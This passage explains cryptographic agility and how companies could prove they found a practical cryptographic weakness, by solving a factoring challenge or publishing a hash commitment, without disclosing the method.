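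NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility means being able to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system. It is useful because nobody has to know in advance which algorithm will fail.

The companies could, in some cases, prove that they had found a practical weakness without revealing how it worked. Suppose they had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Outsiders could publish the product of two huge secret primes, the companies could reply with the primes, and anybody could multiply them to check. But attackers would learn from the reply which algorithm to study, and the test would fail if the weakness were real but too slow to exploit. The companies could instead publish a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the text. After the full text came out, anybody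 could confirm that it matched. The match would show that the companies had the text when they published the fingerprint, but the fingerprint alone wouldn't show that the findings were right.

Their advantage may not last. The companies note that laboratories outside America are also doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If somebody publishes one of the weaknesses, cryptographers everywhere can check the mathematics, and the public will no longer have to take the word of the few who have seen it.
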